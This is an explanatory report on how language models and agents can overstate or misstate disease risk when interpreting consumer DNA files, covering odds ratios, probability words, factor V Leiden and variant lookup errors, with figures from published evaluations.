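# Risk communication errors when language models interpret personal genomic data

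## Personal DNA data and the language models that read it

Language models can now read a person's DNA data and use it to answer health questions. A risk communication error happens when an answer misleads the person about how likely a disease is or how strong the evidence is. A model may warn about a common variant with a tiny effect, report a dangerous variant that appears in the data only because of a laboratory error, or call a person safe after a test that missed most of the relevant variants. People may then pay for needless scans and unproven treatments, or skip screening they need.

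Researchers have tested language models on genetics questions and have spent about two decades studying people who bought their own genetic tests. No controlled study has yet measured how much AI agents overstate risk when they interpret real personal genomes, so claims about agents rest partly on inference from these two areas of research.

The data usually come from direct-to-consumer (DTC) tests, which people buy and receive without a clinician. Lauro, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *Consumer Experiences and Perceptions of Genetic Counseling in Provider‐Mediated Genetic Testing* that over 100 million people have taken one. One seller, 23andMe, holds the DNA of about 13 million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Is Back as Nonprofit Aiming to Reach 100 Million Users* (2026).

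### What a DNA file contains

Customers can download their results as a raw data file. 23andMe's file is plain text, with one line for each position the laboratory tested. Each line gives an identifier, a chromosome, a position and the letters found there, for example "rs4988235, chromosome 2, position 136608646, AG".

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, or the version a person carries there. For example, at one place near the gene for the milk-digesting enzyme lactase, some people have an A and others a G. A person's genotype is the two copies they have at that place, usually one from each parent, such as A/G. Adults with at least one A usually keep producing lactase, so someone with A/G can probably drink milk. The variant's rsID, rs4988235, is its number in a public catalogue. Association studies usually report their findings by rsID, so anyone with a personal DNA file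 can search the literature line by line.

The format is easy to misread. Two dashes in place of the letters can mean that the laboratory could not read the position with confidence, which does not show that the person lacks the variant. DNA also has two complementary strands, on which A pairs with T and C with G. 23andMe reports the letters of the "plus" strand, but much of the research on lactase uses the other strand, so the file's A/G appears there as T/C. The company says that it has individually validated only some of the markers and that the data are not suitable for medical use.

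Most of these files come from a genotyping chip. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, the laboratory washes fragments of a person's DNA over a surface covered in probes, each of which binds one specific site. A computer then reads the fluorescent labels to identify the letter at each site. A typical chip covers 500,000 to 2 million sites, out of an estimated 10 million common single-letter variants. 23andMe's *Difference Between DNA Genotyping & Sequencing* explains that the variants of interest must be identified before a chip can look for them.

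Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of a person's DNA, including variants that nobody has seen before. 23andMe's chip report covers 44 variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. According to Lauro and colleagues, sequencing can detect more than 3,000 variants in these genes that are known to be pathogenic, meaning that experts judge them to cause disease or greatly raise its risk. High prices used to deter consumers from sequencing, but in August 2026 the company Human Longevity (2026) announced whole-genome sequencing for $599.

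A missing line means different things in the two kinds of file. A chip file lists every site on the chip, including those where the person has the usual letter. A file of sequence variants normally lists only differences from a reference genome. In *The average individual genome*, Wright, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) used the genomes of nearly 900,000 adults and counted 4.3 to 5.3 million such differences in a typical person.

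### How variants become risks

About 98% of the variants in a typical genome are common, meaning the less usual version makes up more than 1% of all copies in the population. A single rare variant can sometimes cause a disease, so specialists classify rare variants by whether they do harm.

Laboratories and expert panels submit their variant classifications to ClinVar, a free public archive in the United States. The labels run from benign to pathogenic. The middle label, variant of uncertain significance (VUS), means the evidence does not yet show whether the variant is harmful. Submitters sometimes disagree, and ClinVar displays the conflicts along with the consensus. The stars on each record indicate how much review supports a classification, according to ClinVar's *Variation report*. Difficult variants can go to specialist panels, 40 of which had full approval by April 2026, according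 to a talk by Riggs (2026).

Entries of this kind are common in healthy people. Wright and colleagues found about one to three pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants and about 50 VUS in the average genome, counting only rare variants in genes that cause single-gene diseases. Most of the pathogenic ones were single copies in genes for recessive diseases, which normally develop only when both copies of the gene are faulty. A person with one faulty copy is a carrier, who is usually healthy but can pass it on.

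Even a correct label of "pathogenic" does not give the probability of developing the disease. Estimating that requires the variant's penetrance, the share of people with the variant who develop the disease by a given age. If 60 of every 100 develop it by age 70, penetrance by that age is 60%. 23andMe describes the 44 BRCA variants in its chip report as "highly penetrant", but many other variants in disease genes are much less penetrant.

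Researchers link common variants to disease through association studies, in which they compare the genotypes of many people with and without a disease and look for variants that are more frequent among the patients. Each variant usually changes the risk only slightly. In a hypothetical case, 100 of every 1,000 people without a variant develop a disease by age 80, compared with 150 of every 1,000 people with it.

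| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | Risk in a stated comparison group over a stated period | 10% by age 80, without the variant |
| Absolute risk | Probability that a person develops the disease over a stated period | 15% by age 80, with the variant |
| Relative risk | Risk in one group divided by risk in the comparison group | 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | Odds of disease in one group divided by the odds in another | (150 ÷ 850) ÷ (100 ÷ 900) ≈ 1.59 |

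Most association studies report the odds ratio, which is larger than the relative risk when a variant raises the risk of disease. The gap grows as the disease becomes more common. People can learn little about their own chances from either ratio without knowing the baseline risk. At a baseline of 0.1%, a relative risk of 1.5 means an absolute risk of 0.15%.

A polygenic score combines many variants into one number. For each variant, the calculation takes the number of copies of the risk version that a person carries (*g*, which is 0, 1 or 2), multiplies it by a weight (*w*, usually the logarithm of the odds ratio), and adds up the results:

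score = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

Someone with two copies of a variant weighted 0.10, one copy of a variant weighted 0.05 and no copies of a third has a polygenic score of 0.25. The score is meaningful only in comparison with other people's scores, and a place in the top tenth is not a probability of illness. 23andMe sells polygenic reports on conditions including high LDL cholesterol, asthma and anxiety. With enough scores, nearly everyone ranks high on something. When Wright and colleagues applied scores for 28 diseases, the average person was in the top 10% for about three, as expected from arithmetic, since a tenth of 28 is 2.8.

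### From file to advice

A person or program turns a DNA file into advice in six steps: parsing the file, looking up the variants, choosing a risk figure, comparing it with a baseline, putting the result into words and suggesting an action. A mistake at any step carries through to the later ones.

Parsing turns the text into a table that a program can use. The program has to identify which company made the file and which edition of the reference genome it follows, because the same variant can have different position numbers in different editions. Free software, such as the snps library, does this automatically. In an example from its documentation, snps loads a file, identifies the source as 23andMe and the reference edition as "build 37", and lists 991,767 variants.

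The lookup matches those variants against databases such as ClinVar, the GWAS Catalog of association studies and gnomAD, which records how common each variant is. It has to compare the person's DNA letters as well as the rsID, because a chip file has a line for a tested BRCA1 site whether or not the person has the harmful version. A program that matched only rsIDs would report every customer as a carrier.

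Choosing a risk figure takes more judgement. A rare variant may have a ClinVar label but no good estimate of penetrance, and a common variant may have several odds ratios from studies of different populations. The right baseline depends on age, sex, family history and the period the risk covers, but the DNA file reveals only sex.

The model then describes the risk in words. In the invented example, it could tell the person that their risk by age 80 is 15% instead of the 10% it would be without the variant, that their odds are 59% higher, or just that the variant "increases risk". All three statements are true, but they leave quite different impressions. The model could also suggest a confirmatory test, a visit to a doctor, a supplement or nothing at all.

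Medical laboratories follow a similar sequence, with an extra stage at the start. *A Systematic Review on the Generative AI Applications in Human Medical Genomics* (Changalidis, Barbitoff and colleagues, 2025) describes staff gathering the patient's history and clinical information before anyone analyses the DNA. A person who uploads a file to a chatbot skips that stage unless they supply this information, either unprompted or in answer to the chatbot's questions.

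23andMe's genetic health risk reports show whether customers have variants associated with a higher risk of a disease, but do not describe their overall risk of the disease. The company also tells customers to confirm results with an independent test before they take any medical action. A chatbot user can ask for an estimate of the overall risk, which the report leaves out.

### Chatbots that remember and agents that look things up

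A plain chatbot answers a question about rs4988235 from patterns learned in training. It may recall the variant correctly, confuse it with another, or give a classification that laboratories have since revised. Its recall is very good on textbook questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-ceiling accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The errors were concentrated in questions that involved probability calculations or changing knowledge, and estimating risk from a DNA file involves both.

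The size of raw DNA files is also a practical obstacle. GenomeGist, a free web tool, cuts a raw file of more than 600,000 variants down to about 600, small enough to upload to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The tool's maker, rather than the model or the user, therefore decides which variants come up for discussion.

An agent is a language model that can run code, query databases and carry out many steps on its own. An agent given the whole file can write a program to parse it, look up the variants in ClinVar, read the results and search again. Developers often equip agents with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for one kind of job. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes ClinGeX, a clinical genomics system with 105 skills: 27 for guiding the work, 40 for searching and 38 for analysis.

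Live databases largely solve the problem of outdated memory, but they help less with choosing a risk figure. The summary command of the skill in Remote OpenClaw's *ClinVar Database* returns a significance label, a star rating and basic data on the associated condition, but no probability. The agent still has to find the penetrance and baseline risk elsewhere or rely on memory. Because an agent can check every line of a file, it also has many more chances of encountering a laboratory error.

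### Products and current use

23andMe released an AI Health Summary to customers in its beta testing programme on March 26, 2026. Hur (2026) presented it in *Help Shape the Future of Healthcare* as a way to connect genetic results with blood tests and lifestyle data and turn them into recommendations. In May, 23andMe (2026) announced that members could add their medical records. The company's AI assistant, DaNA, writes the summary, and 23andMe warns that the content is "not individually reviewed". In its chat function, however, DaNA answers from the company's articles and, according to 23andMe, cannot see a customer's genetic results.

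OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on January 11 (Epstein Becker Green, *Health Care Without the Hospital*, 2026). Both let users connect medical records and wellness data. In July, OpenAI began opening its product to adults across the United States (Campbell, *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*, 2026). Some genetics companies let customers connect their DNA data to chatbots. SelfDecode, for example, lets customers link their accounts to ChatGPT or Claude and advertises data from 200 million variants. No ordinary genotyping chip reads that many, so most of them are presumably statistical estimates.

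Hobbyists have built their own pipelines. Graves (2026), in *Personal Genomics*, published a skill that lets agents analyse raw files from four testing companies on the user's own computer. The *Genomic Reasoning Agent* runs in a web browser and compares a 23andMe file with ClinVar, the GWAS Catalog and gnomAD.

No company appears to have published a count of how many people use these tools with a DNA file. Hundreds of millions of people a week turn to ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records* (2026), but that figure covers all health questions. 23andMe's figure of more than 30,000 beta testers covers the whole testing programme, not just the Health Summary.

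Individual accounts show how little effort it takes to have a language model interpret a DNA file. In a January account on glia.ca (2026), Claude turned an AncestryDNA file of 664,421 variants into a report on health, traits and ancestry in 12 minutes, from a single prompt. Crosa (2026), in *Analysis of my DNA*, was more careful. He had Claude write a program to parse his file, then compared the output with his official 23andMe reports before exploring further. *Send Claude your chromosomes*, in the newsletter The Morning Bergeron, urged readers to let Claude control their browser and request their file. Its author had recently had colon cancer removed, and was encouraged by a result that mentioned people who live past 100.

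## What it means to overstate a genetic risk

A language model overstates a genetic risk when its answer leads a person to think a disease is more likely than the evidence supports. This can happen even when every figure in the answer is correct. In the invented example used earlier, the risk by age 80 is 10% without a variant and 15% with it. A model could exaggerate the risk of someone with the variant in five ways:

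- It gives a wrong number, such as a risk of 30% instead of 15%, because it misremembers a study or relies on an outdated one.
- It treats the odds ratio of 1.59 as a relative risk and describes the disease as 59% more likely, when it is 50% more likely.
- It reports a 50% higher risk without mentioning the baseline of 10%.
- It compares the person with the lowest-risk group, people without the variant, when the person assumes a comparison with the average. If half the population has the variant, the average risk is 12.5%, and someone with the variant is only 20% above it.
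- It uses a label, such as "high risk", that is stronger than the number justifies.

These errors need different remedies. A better database can correct a wrong number, but it will not supply a missing baseline or tone down a label. A fact-checker comparing the answer with the published studies would accept "a 50% higher risk" because it is true, even though it omits the baseline risk.

The choice of comparison group matters most for very common variants. If 80% of people had the variant in the example, the average risk would be 14%, and the risk for someone with the variant would be only 7% above average, even though the relative risk of 1.5 would still be correct.

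### Odds ratios mistaken for relative risks

The odds of a disease are the number of people who develop it divided by the number who do not. At a risk of 20%, 20 people develop the disease for every 80 who do not, so the odds are 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, so one person develops the disease for every two who do not, and the risk is one in three, or 33%. A model that doubled the risk instead of the odds would report 40%.

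The general conversion from an odds ratio (OR) to a relative risk (RR), where *p* is the baseline risk, is:

RR = OR / (1 − *p* + *p* × OR)

Stroke researchers use an equivalent formula, according to *A review of risk concepts and models*. With an odds ratio of 2, it gives these results:

| Baseline risk | Relative risk | Actual risk | Risk if the odds ratio is read as a relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
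| 1% | 1.98 | 1.98% | 2% |
| 10% | 1.82 | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 33% | 40% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 67% | 100% |

According to *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*, a rule of thumb is that the odds ratio approximates the relative risk when no more than 10% of people develop the disease. This works for the small odds ratios typical of common variants. But with an odds ratio of 5 and a baseline risk of 10%, the relative risk is about 3.6, so the actual risk is about 36%, not the 50% you get by multiplying the baseline by the odds ratio.

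Researchers usually adjust odds ratios for differences between the groups, such as age and sex. Converting an adjusted odds ratio to a relative risk can still exaggerate the relative risk if the disease is common and the baseline risk varies a lot from person to person. Geneticists use the conversion anyway because it needs little data. *Selection on Alleles Affecting Human Longevity and Late-Life Disease*, which deals with the gene APOE, applies it to cardiovascular disease with the caveat that it cannot account for confounding.

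For a rare disease, misreading the odds ratio makes almost no difference. Leaving out the baseline can make a great deal.

### "Five times the risk" of a blood clot

Factor V Leiden is a variant that makes one of the blood's clotting proteins harder to switch off. About 5% of people of European descent have it, nearly all with a single copy. It raises the risk of venous thromboembolism, in which a clot forms in a vein, often in the leg, and may travel to the lungs.

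*Prevention of Venous Thromboembolism in 2020 and Beyond* gives a widely used figure, a three- to five-fold increase in the risk of a first clot. Most newer estimates for people with one copy are lower. Alnor, Gils and Vinholt (2024), in *Venous thromboembolism risk in adults with hereditary thrombophilia*, pooled earlier studies and calculated an odds ratio of 2.97. The result depended heavily on study design. Case-control studies, which compare people who have had a clot with people who have not, gave 3.68, while cohort studies, which follow groups over time, gave 1.56. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, people with one copy had first clots at 2.36 times the usual rate, according to *JAK2-mutant clonal hematopoiesis is associated with venous thromboembolism*.

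Having two copies is much rarer and more dangerous than having one, and Alnor and colleagues found that it carried an odds ratio of 7.38 for a first clot. A model that tells someone with one copy that they have "five times the risk" is probably giving a wrong number, or at least one from the top of the range.

Suppose the variant did multiply the risk of a clot by five. About 1 in 1,000 people have a clot in a given year, so the risk for someone with the variant would be 5 in 1,000. Of every 1,000 people with the variant, 995 would have no clot that year, compared with 999 in the general population. "Five times the risk" would not be an overstatement, but an answer that gave only that figure could still mislead, because the reader would have to guess the starting point. People tend to find relative increases more alarming than the absolute figures warrant, according to *Polygenic risk scores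 in clinical applications*. Expert bodies, including the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, recommend giving polygenic results as absolute risks over a stated period, combined with other risk factors. The same reasoning applies to a single variant.

The choice of period can also distort how large a risk seems, because almost any risk looks small over a single year. In a family study described in *Thrombophilia Testing After VTE and in Related Clinical Contexts*, 0.28% of people with the variant had a clot each year, compared with 0.09% of their relatives without it. That is about 2 extra clots per 1,000 people a year. If those rates stayed constant for 40 years, 10.6% of people with the variant would have a clot, compared with 3.5% of those without it. Someone deciding whether to take a contraceptive pill needs a figure for the next few years, while someone curious about their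 general health may want the lifetime figure.

Absolute risks are uncertain too. *Thrombophilia Testing* puts the lifetime risk of a clot with the variant at 11%, with over half of the clots following a trigger such as surgery, injury or pregnancy. It also gives a yearly rate of 0.45% to 0.67% for people who have not had a clot. Even at the lower rate, their cumulative risk would reach 11% in about 26 years, so the two figures are hard to reconcile, and an agent that found only one would have no reason to suspect a problem.

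The usual medical labels for factor V Leiden are milder than a customer might expect. Alnor and colleagues class one copy as a low-risk inherited clotting disorder, and specialists reserve "high risk" for two copies. A model that calls one copy "high risk" overstates the risk, even if it then gives the right percentage.

### Probability words

Models often describe risks in words, and people disagree about what the words mean. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to interpret ten such words in simulated patient questions. They compared the answers with lay people's interpretations and, for four of the words, with European Commission guidance on describing drug side effects.

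| Word | European guidance | Lay people's average | Averages of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 1.6–6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 41.8–80.0% |

The four models' estimates for "common" ranged from 16.5% (Claude) to 65.5% (Gemini), all above the European maximum of 10%. If a leaflet called a complication "common" in the European sense, any of the four could report a much higher percentage than that definition allows.

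When the model chooses the word itself, it can overstate or understate the risk. ChatGPT-4o interpreted "rare" as 4.9%. If it described a 5% risk as "rare", a typical lay reader would imagine 10%, while a doctor who followed the European definition would imagine 0.1% at most. The European definition applies to drug side effects, and nobody has set an equivalent standard for genetic risks.

When Jackson and colleagues did not insist on a percentage, the models often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini gave none in about 93% of their answers, Grok in 76% and Claude in 31%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of leaving out the number by 4.63, although the increase in frequency was smaller. Claude, for example, gave no number in 43% of its answers to anxious questions, compared with 31% overall. Answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer.

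Jackson and colleagues ran their tests in March 2025, and two later studies covered newer models. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability 11 words convey outside any medical context. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but tended to assign higher probabilities, such as about 51% for "possible", compared with 37% for people. In the earlier medical test, the four models' average for "possible" was 30%, below the lay average of 43%, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the models and the question.

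Petridis and colleagues point out that a bias towards higher numbers could falsely reassure people. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than the reader has in mind, the reader will underestimate the risk. This assumes that models choose words the same way they interpret them. To check, the researchers asked each model to turn a number into a word and later turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 percentage points of the first on average. Four of the weaker models were off by more than 26 points, a larger error than if they had answered "50" every time.

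Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated predictions, some of them about cancer or severe allergic reactions to drugs, and asked them to choose the best description of each set from a fixed list. All nine tended to choose words that were too strong. The bias was tiny for GPT-5.4, whose choices closely matched expert usage. Most of the others were small models that few people would use for health advice.

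GPT-5.4 did much worse at describing how uncertain the predictions were. Like the other models, it mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the data. Genetic results often need a description of their uncertainty because the best estimate may come from a single small study.

The lowest probability in the test was about 5%, so the test doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would describe a yearly risk of 0.3%, as with factor V Leiden. The companies behind GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have also since released newer models.

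A technology columnist described a similar problem with uncertainty in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) after asking chatbots to assess his Apple Watch data. His recorded resting heart rate had jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggested that the measurement had changed rather than his heart. ChatGPT treated the figures as a clear health signal. This was one person's experience and did not involve DNA.

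### Summaries that drop the limits of a study

An agent that looks up a variant usually has to summarise research papers, where it can again exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions that were broader than the originals. A model might drop the description of who took part, change a past result ("was associated with") into a present-tense fact ("is associated with"), or turn a finding into a recommendation.

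In the three worst performers, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the share of texts with broad conclusions rose by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did best, although the newest of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a rise of 20 points, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5 at 21. Asking for accuracy often made the results worse. When the researchers told DeepSeek not to introduce inaccuracies, its rise went from 26 to 67 points. The same instruction reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 11 points to 4.

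The paper also presents an odds ratio as a relative risk. Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the original abstracts to contain broad conclusions. They found such conclusions in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and, with the simplest prompt, in 89 of LLaMA's 100 summaries, which is about 4.5 times as many. Their headline comparison, that models were "nearly five times more likely" than human experts to generalise, is also an odds ratio. If a fifth of the experts' summaries contained broad conclusions, the relative risk would be about 2.7.

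A change of tense is unlikely to affect anyone's view of their own health, so these rates do not measure how often a model would exaggerate a genetic risk. Leaving out who the participants were is more serious. A study might find that a variant raised the risk of heart disease among European men over 60. If a model shortens this to "the variant raises the risk of heart disease", a 30-year-old woman in Korea may think the finding applies to her.

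Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites the experiment alongside earlier work by Tang and colleagues, who found that models sometimes overstated medical evidence and sometimes described it more vaguely than the original did.

### Which way errors should run

Although a missed disease can be fatal, it is not always safer for a model to overstate a genetic risk. For people with one copy of the factor V Leiden variant and no symptoms, the yearly risk of a clot is about the same as the yearly risk of major bleeding if they took blood thinners, so doctors do not routinely prescribe the drugs. An inflated risk estimate could lead someone to seek a treatment that is as dangerous as the condition. Understating the risk can also do harm, because contraceptive pills and pregnancy further increase the risk of a clot, and a woman with the variant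 may want to take that into account.

A model can be cautious without changing its risk estimate. It can give its best estimate and recommend a confirmatory test because a mistake would have serious consequences. If it raises the estimate instead, a doctor who adds their own safety margin will count the same caution twice.

Declining to give a number also affects how readers judge a risk, because a reader who sees only the word "common" will supply a figure, and the lay average is 59%. Some reticence is still reasonable. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring penalised models for avoiding extreme words, which may be the right choice in a conversation about cancer. For many rare variants, it is also accurate to answer that no good estimate exists.

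The same product can err in both directions. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They used 60 medical cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared the chatbot's advice with that of three physicians. The chatbot recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of the non-urgent cases and not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies.

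Errors at the two ends of a scale can only run towards the middle, which partly explains the pattern. The high error rates still suggest that the chatbot tended towards moderate answers. A model with the same tendency in genetics would overstate small risks and understate large ones. Since most variants in a DNA file have little or no effect, it would give far more false alarms than false reassurances, but the false reassurances would go to the people at highest risk. No one has tested whether models behave this way with genetic data.

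### What researchers have not measured

No published study appears to have given language models real personal genomes and compared the risks they reported with the correct ones. How often chatbots and agents make each of the five errors is therefore unknown.

The closest studies measure skills other than explaining risk. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* uses 426 test questions on variant interpretation, the strength of the evidence linking genes to diseases, and the use of genetic findings in treatment. All of them require conclusions from professional evidence, so an agent could answer every one correctly and still explain a risk badly to a customer.

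*Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification* (2026) describes an agent that graded the severity of 10,652 inherited symptoms and conditions. Between 5.7% and 14.1% of its claims lacked support, depending on the severity grade. This gives some idea of how often an agent with access to the literature makes unfounded statements, but the study concerns severity rather than probability, and a devastating disease can still be very unlikely.

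Research on genetics chatbots for patients is older and mostly concerns chatbots that don't use language models. In *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment*, Scalia, Laprise and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of chatbots for hereditary cancer, excluding language models. Most of the chatbots followed fixed scripts. The studies most often measured what users thought of the experience, and technical performance was among the least common measures.

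Studies of probability words leave out the phrases that matter most in genetics, which are comparisons such as "more likely". Petridis and colleagues did not test these comparisons, and they note that "more likely" could describe a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%.

A direct test would need DNA files that specialists had already interpreted, along with questions that ordinary customers ask. Researchers would record the number, baseline, comparison group and label in each answer. They would also need to ask readers what they now believed their risk was, because "five times the risk" could pass a fact check and still mislead them.

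## Errors about single variants

A language model has to identify a variant correctly before it can describe the risk. It can assign an rsID to the wrong gene, pick the wrong DNA letter as the harmful one, give a wrong or outdated classification, or present weak evidence as settled. Researchers have tested for several of these errors, though often on models from 2024 and 2025 that companies have since replaced. Those error rates don't describe current models, but the difficulties that caused the errors remain.

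### The wrong gene

dbSNP, the public US catalogue that issues rsIDs, numbers variants roughly in order of submission. The number therefore contains no clue to the gene, the chromosome or the disease. Nobody can work out from the digits that rs34637584 lies in LRRK2, a gene involved in Parkinson's disease. A language model can only learn the connection from text that mentions both. Thousands of documents discuss the best-known variants, but dbSNP has more than a billion entries, and most of them appear in hardly any text.

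A model that has not learned the connection may still give an answer that looks right. Something similar happens with DOIs, the codes that identify journal articles. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model tried to reconstruct the details of 50 publications. The model got 15 of the dates right, but all 12 of the DOIs it supplied were wrong.

Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *ChatTogoVar*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o answered questions about variants from memory. They combined 50 question templates with 30 rsIDs and drew 150 of the resulting questions at random. Two specialists scored the answers of three systems: GPT-4o alone; ChatTogoVar, which gives GPT-4o records from the Japanese variant database TogoVar; and VarChat, an older tool that summarises the literature on a variant.

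| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o alone | VarChat | ChatTogoVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.35 | 5.16 | 7.94 |
| Evidence support | 2.76 | 7.69 | 8.28 |
| Clarity and conciseness | 6.95 | 6.52 | 8.61 |

When the researchers asked about rs34637584, a variant associated with Parkinson's disease, GPT-4o placed it in the wrong gene, PTEN, and linked it to PTEN hamartoma tumour syndrome, a rare disorder that raises the risk of several cancers. Someone with the variant would have received a false alarm about cancer and no warning about Parkinson's. GPT-4o made similar mistakes with other variants.

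GPT-4o's answers were mostly wrong but scored higher for clarity than VarChat's, so a customer might not notice the errors. GPT-4o also graded its own answers leniently. On the full pool of 1,500 questions, it gave its unaided answers 5.92 for accuracy, so asking it to double-check them would have been a weak safeguard.

*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used more obscure variants. Two of the benchmark's 16 sets of 100 questions use randomly chosen variants. In one set, the model has to name the chromosome a variant is on, and in the other, the gene it is associated with. GPT-4o got almost all of the chromosome questions wrong, and web access made little difference to either set, probably because so few web pages mention these variants. With access to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information,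 which runs dbSNP, GPT-4o answered every question in both sets correctly. *GeneGPT* (2023) had reported the same contrast: ChatGPT named the right gene for none of the variants, while a system with database access named it for all of them.

Random variants are a harder test than most customers' questions, which tend to be about variants that have been in the news or in a company's reports. A model would probably misplace those variants much less often.

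Database access helps only if the model can use it. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) tested three open models with the same tools on ten questions that required matching variants to genes. Qwen got all ten right, Llama got three and Qwen-Coder got two. Qwen-Coder could write the database request but failed to find the answer in the reply.

Research papers often don't use rsIDs, which is a further problem for an agent that searches them. They may call rs34637584 "Gly2019Ser", after the change in the protein, or "c.6055G>A", after the change in the gene's DNA. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) had to compile a list of synonyms for each variant before matching it to the literature.

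### The wrong allele

Alleles are the alternative versions of the DNA at one position. An rsID identifies the position, which can have more than two alleles, and one may be harmful while another is harmless. In *Reclassification Is All You Missed*, Ravi, Nie and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with synthetic patient posts they wrote to test their software. Of the 1,389 posts that gave an rsID and reached the ClinVar lookup, 476 matched more than one ClinVar record. A model that answers a question about an rsID without asking which alleles the person has may describe one that the person doesn't carry.

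A model can also name the wrong allele when the file and a paper report opposite strands of DNA. In the lactase example, the file and the papers use different letters, so a reader can notice the mismatch. When the two alleles are C and G, or A and T, the mismatch is hidden because both strands give the same pair of letters.

The variant rs1333049, which is associated with coronary artery disease, has the alleles C and G. On the plus strand, C raises the risk. In a study that used the opposite strand, the risk allele would appear as G. A model that combined that study with a plus-strand file would give people with two copies of the risk allele the result meant for people with none, and vice versa. To avoid this error, the model would have to check which strand the study used, or compare how common each letter is in the study and in the general population.

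Models may also assume that the rarer allele is the harmful one. This is often true of variants that cause rare diseases, but for common diseases the risk allele is frequently the more common one, and the rarer allele slightly lowers risk.

No published test appears to measure how often language models name the wrong risk allele. Most benchmarks check whether a model identifies the correct gene, chromosome or classification, and a model can get all three right but still tell a person the opposite of what their genotype means.

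### The wrong or outdated classification

Specialists classify a rare variant using a list of criteria, such as how common it is and whether laboratory experiments show damage. *VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the numerical evidence for 100 variants and asked them to apply five of these criteria. Each of the five labels, from benign to pathogenic, had 20 variants, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Claude 3 Opus scored about 21% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 50%, with GPT-4o in between.

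When the models misclassified a variant, they mostly labelled it "uncertain". In one version of the test, Claude 3 Opus gave that label to 87.5% of the pathogenic variants, and GPT-4o gave it to 72.5% of the likely pathogenic ones. These errors would understate a risk. But the correct answers came from a simplified formula rather than expert panels, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

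The models also did poorly here when they had to rely on memory. One criterion applies when ClinVar already lists the same protein change as harmful. Without help, the models almost never identified these cases. When the prompt included whether ClinVar had such a listing, Gemini and GPT-4o applied the criterion almost perfectly.

A classification that was correct during a model's training can also go out of date, because laboratories revise their classifications as evidence accumulates. Ravi and colleagues cite a large study of hereditary cancer testing in which laboratories reclassified 7.7% of the distinct variants of uncertain significance. Because some of those variants were common among the patients, the changes affected 24.9% of the uncertain results patients had received. Most of the reclassified variants turned out to be benign or likely benign, so an old "uncertain" result usually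 looks more worrying than it should.

Patients often don't hear about these changes. In a US survey cited in the same paper, only 40% of cancer genetic counsellors and 12.5% of oncologists said they often contacted patients again after a reclassification. An AI agent that rechecks old results could be useful if it can tell a real change from an apparent one.

Ravi and colleagues analyzed 3.9 million public posts from 32 Reddit health communities. A language model picked out 11,253 posts that mentioned a genetic result that might need a fresh look. Most did not name a specific uncertain variant, and the software could match only 399 to a ClinVar classification. In 123 of these, the current classification differed from the one the software found for the test date.

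Most of the 123 differences were probably not changes. The software had compared a single laboratory's submission for the earlier date with ClinVar's current overall classification. The researchers checked archived copies of ClinVar and found that in 78 cases the overall classification had been the same at the time of the test. The other 45 had changed or first appeared in ClinVar since then. In many of the 78, laboratories had already disagreed when the person took the test. Telling those people that their result had changed would have been a mistake, even though both classifications were in the database.

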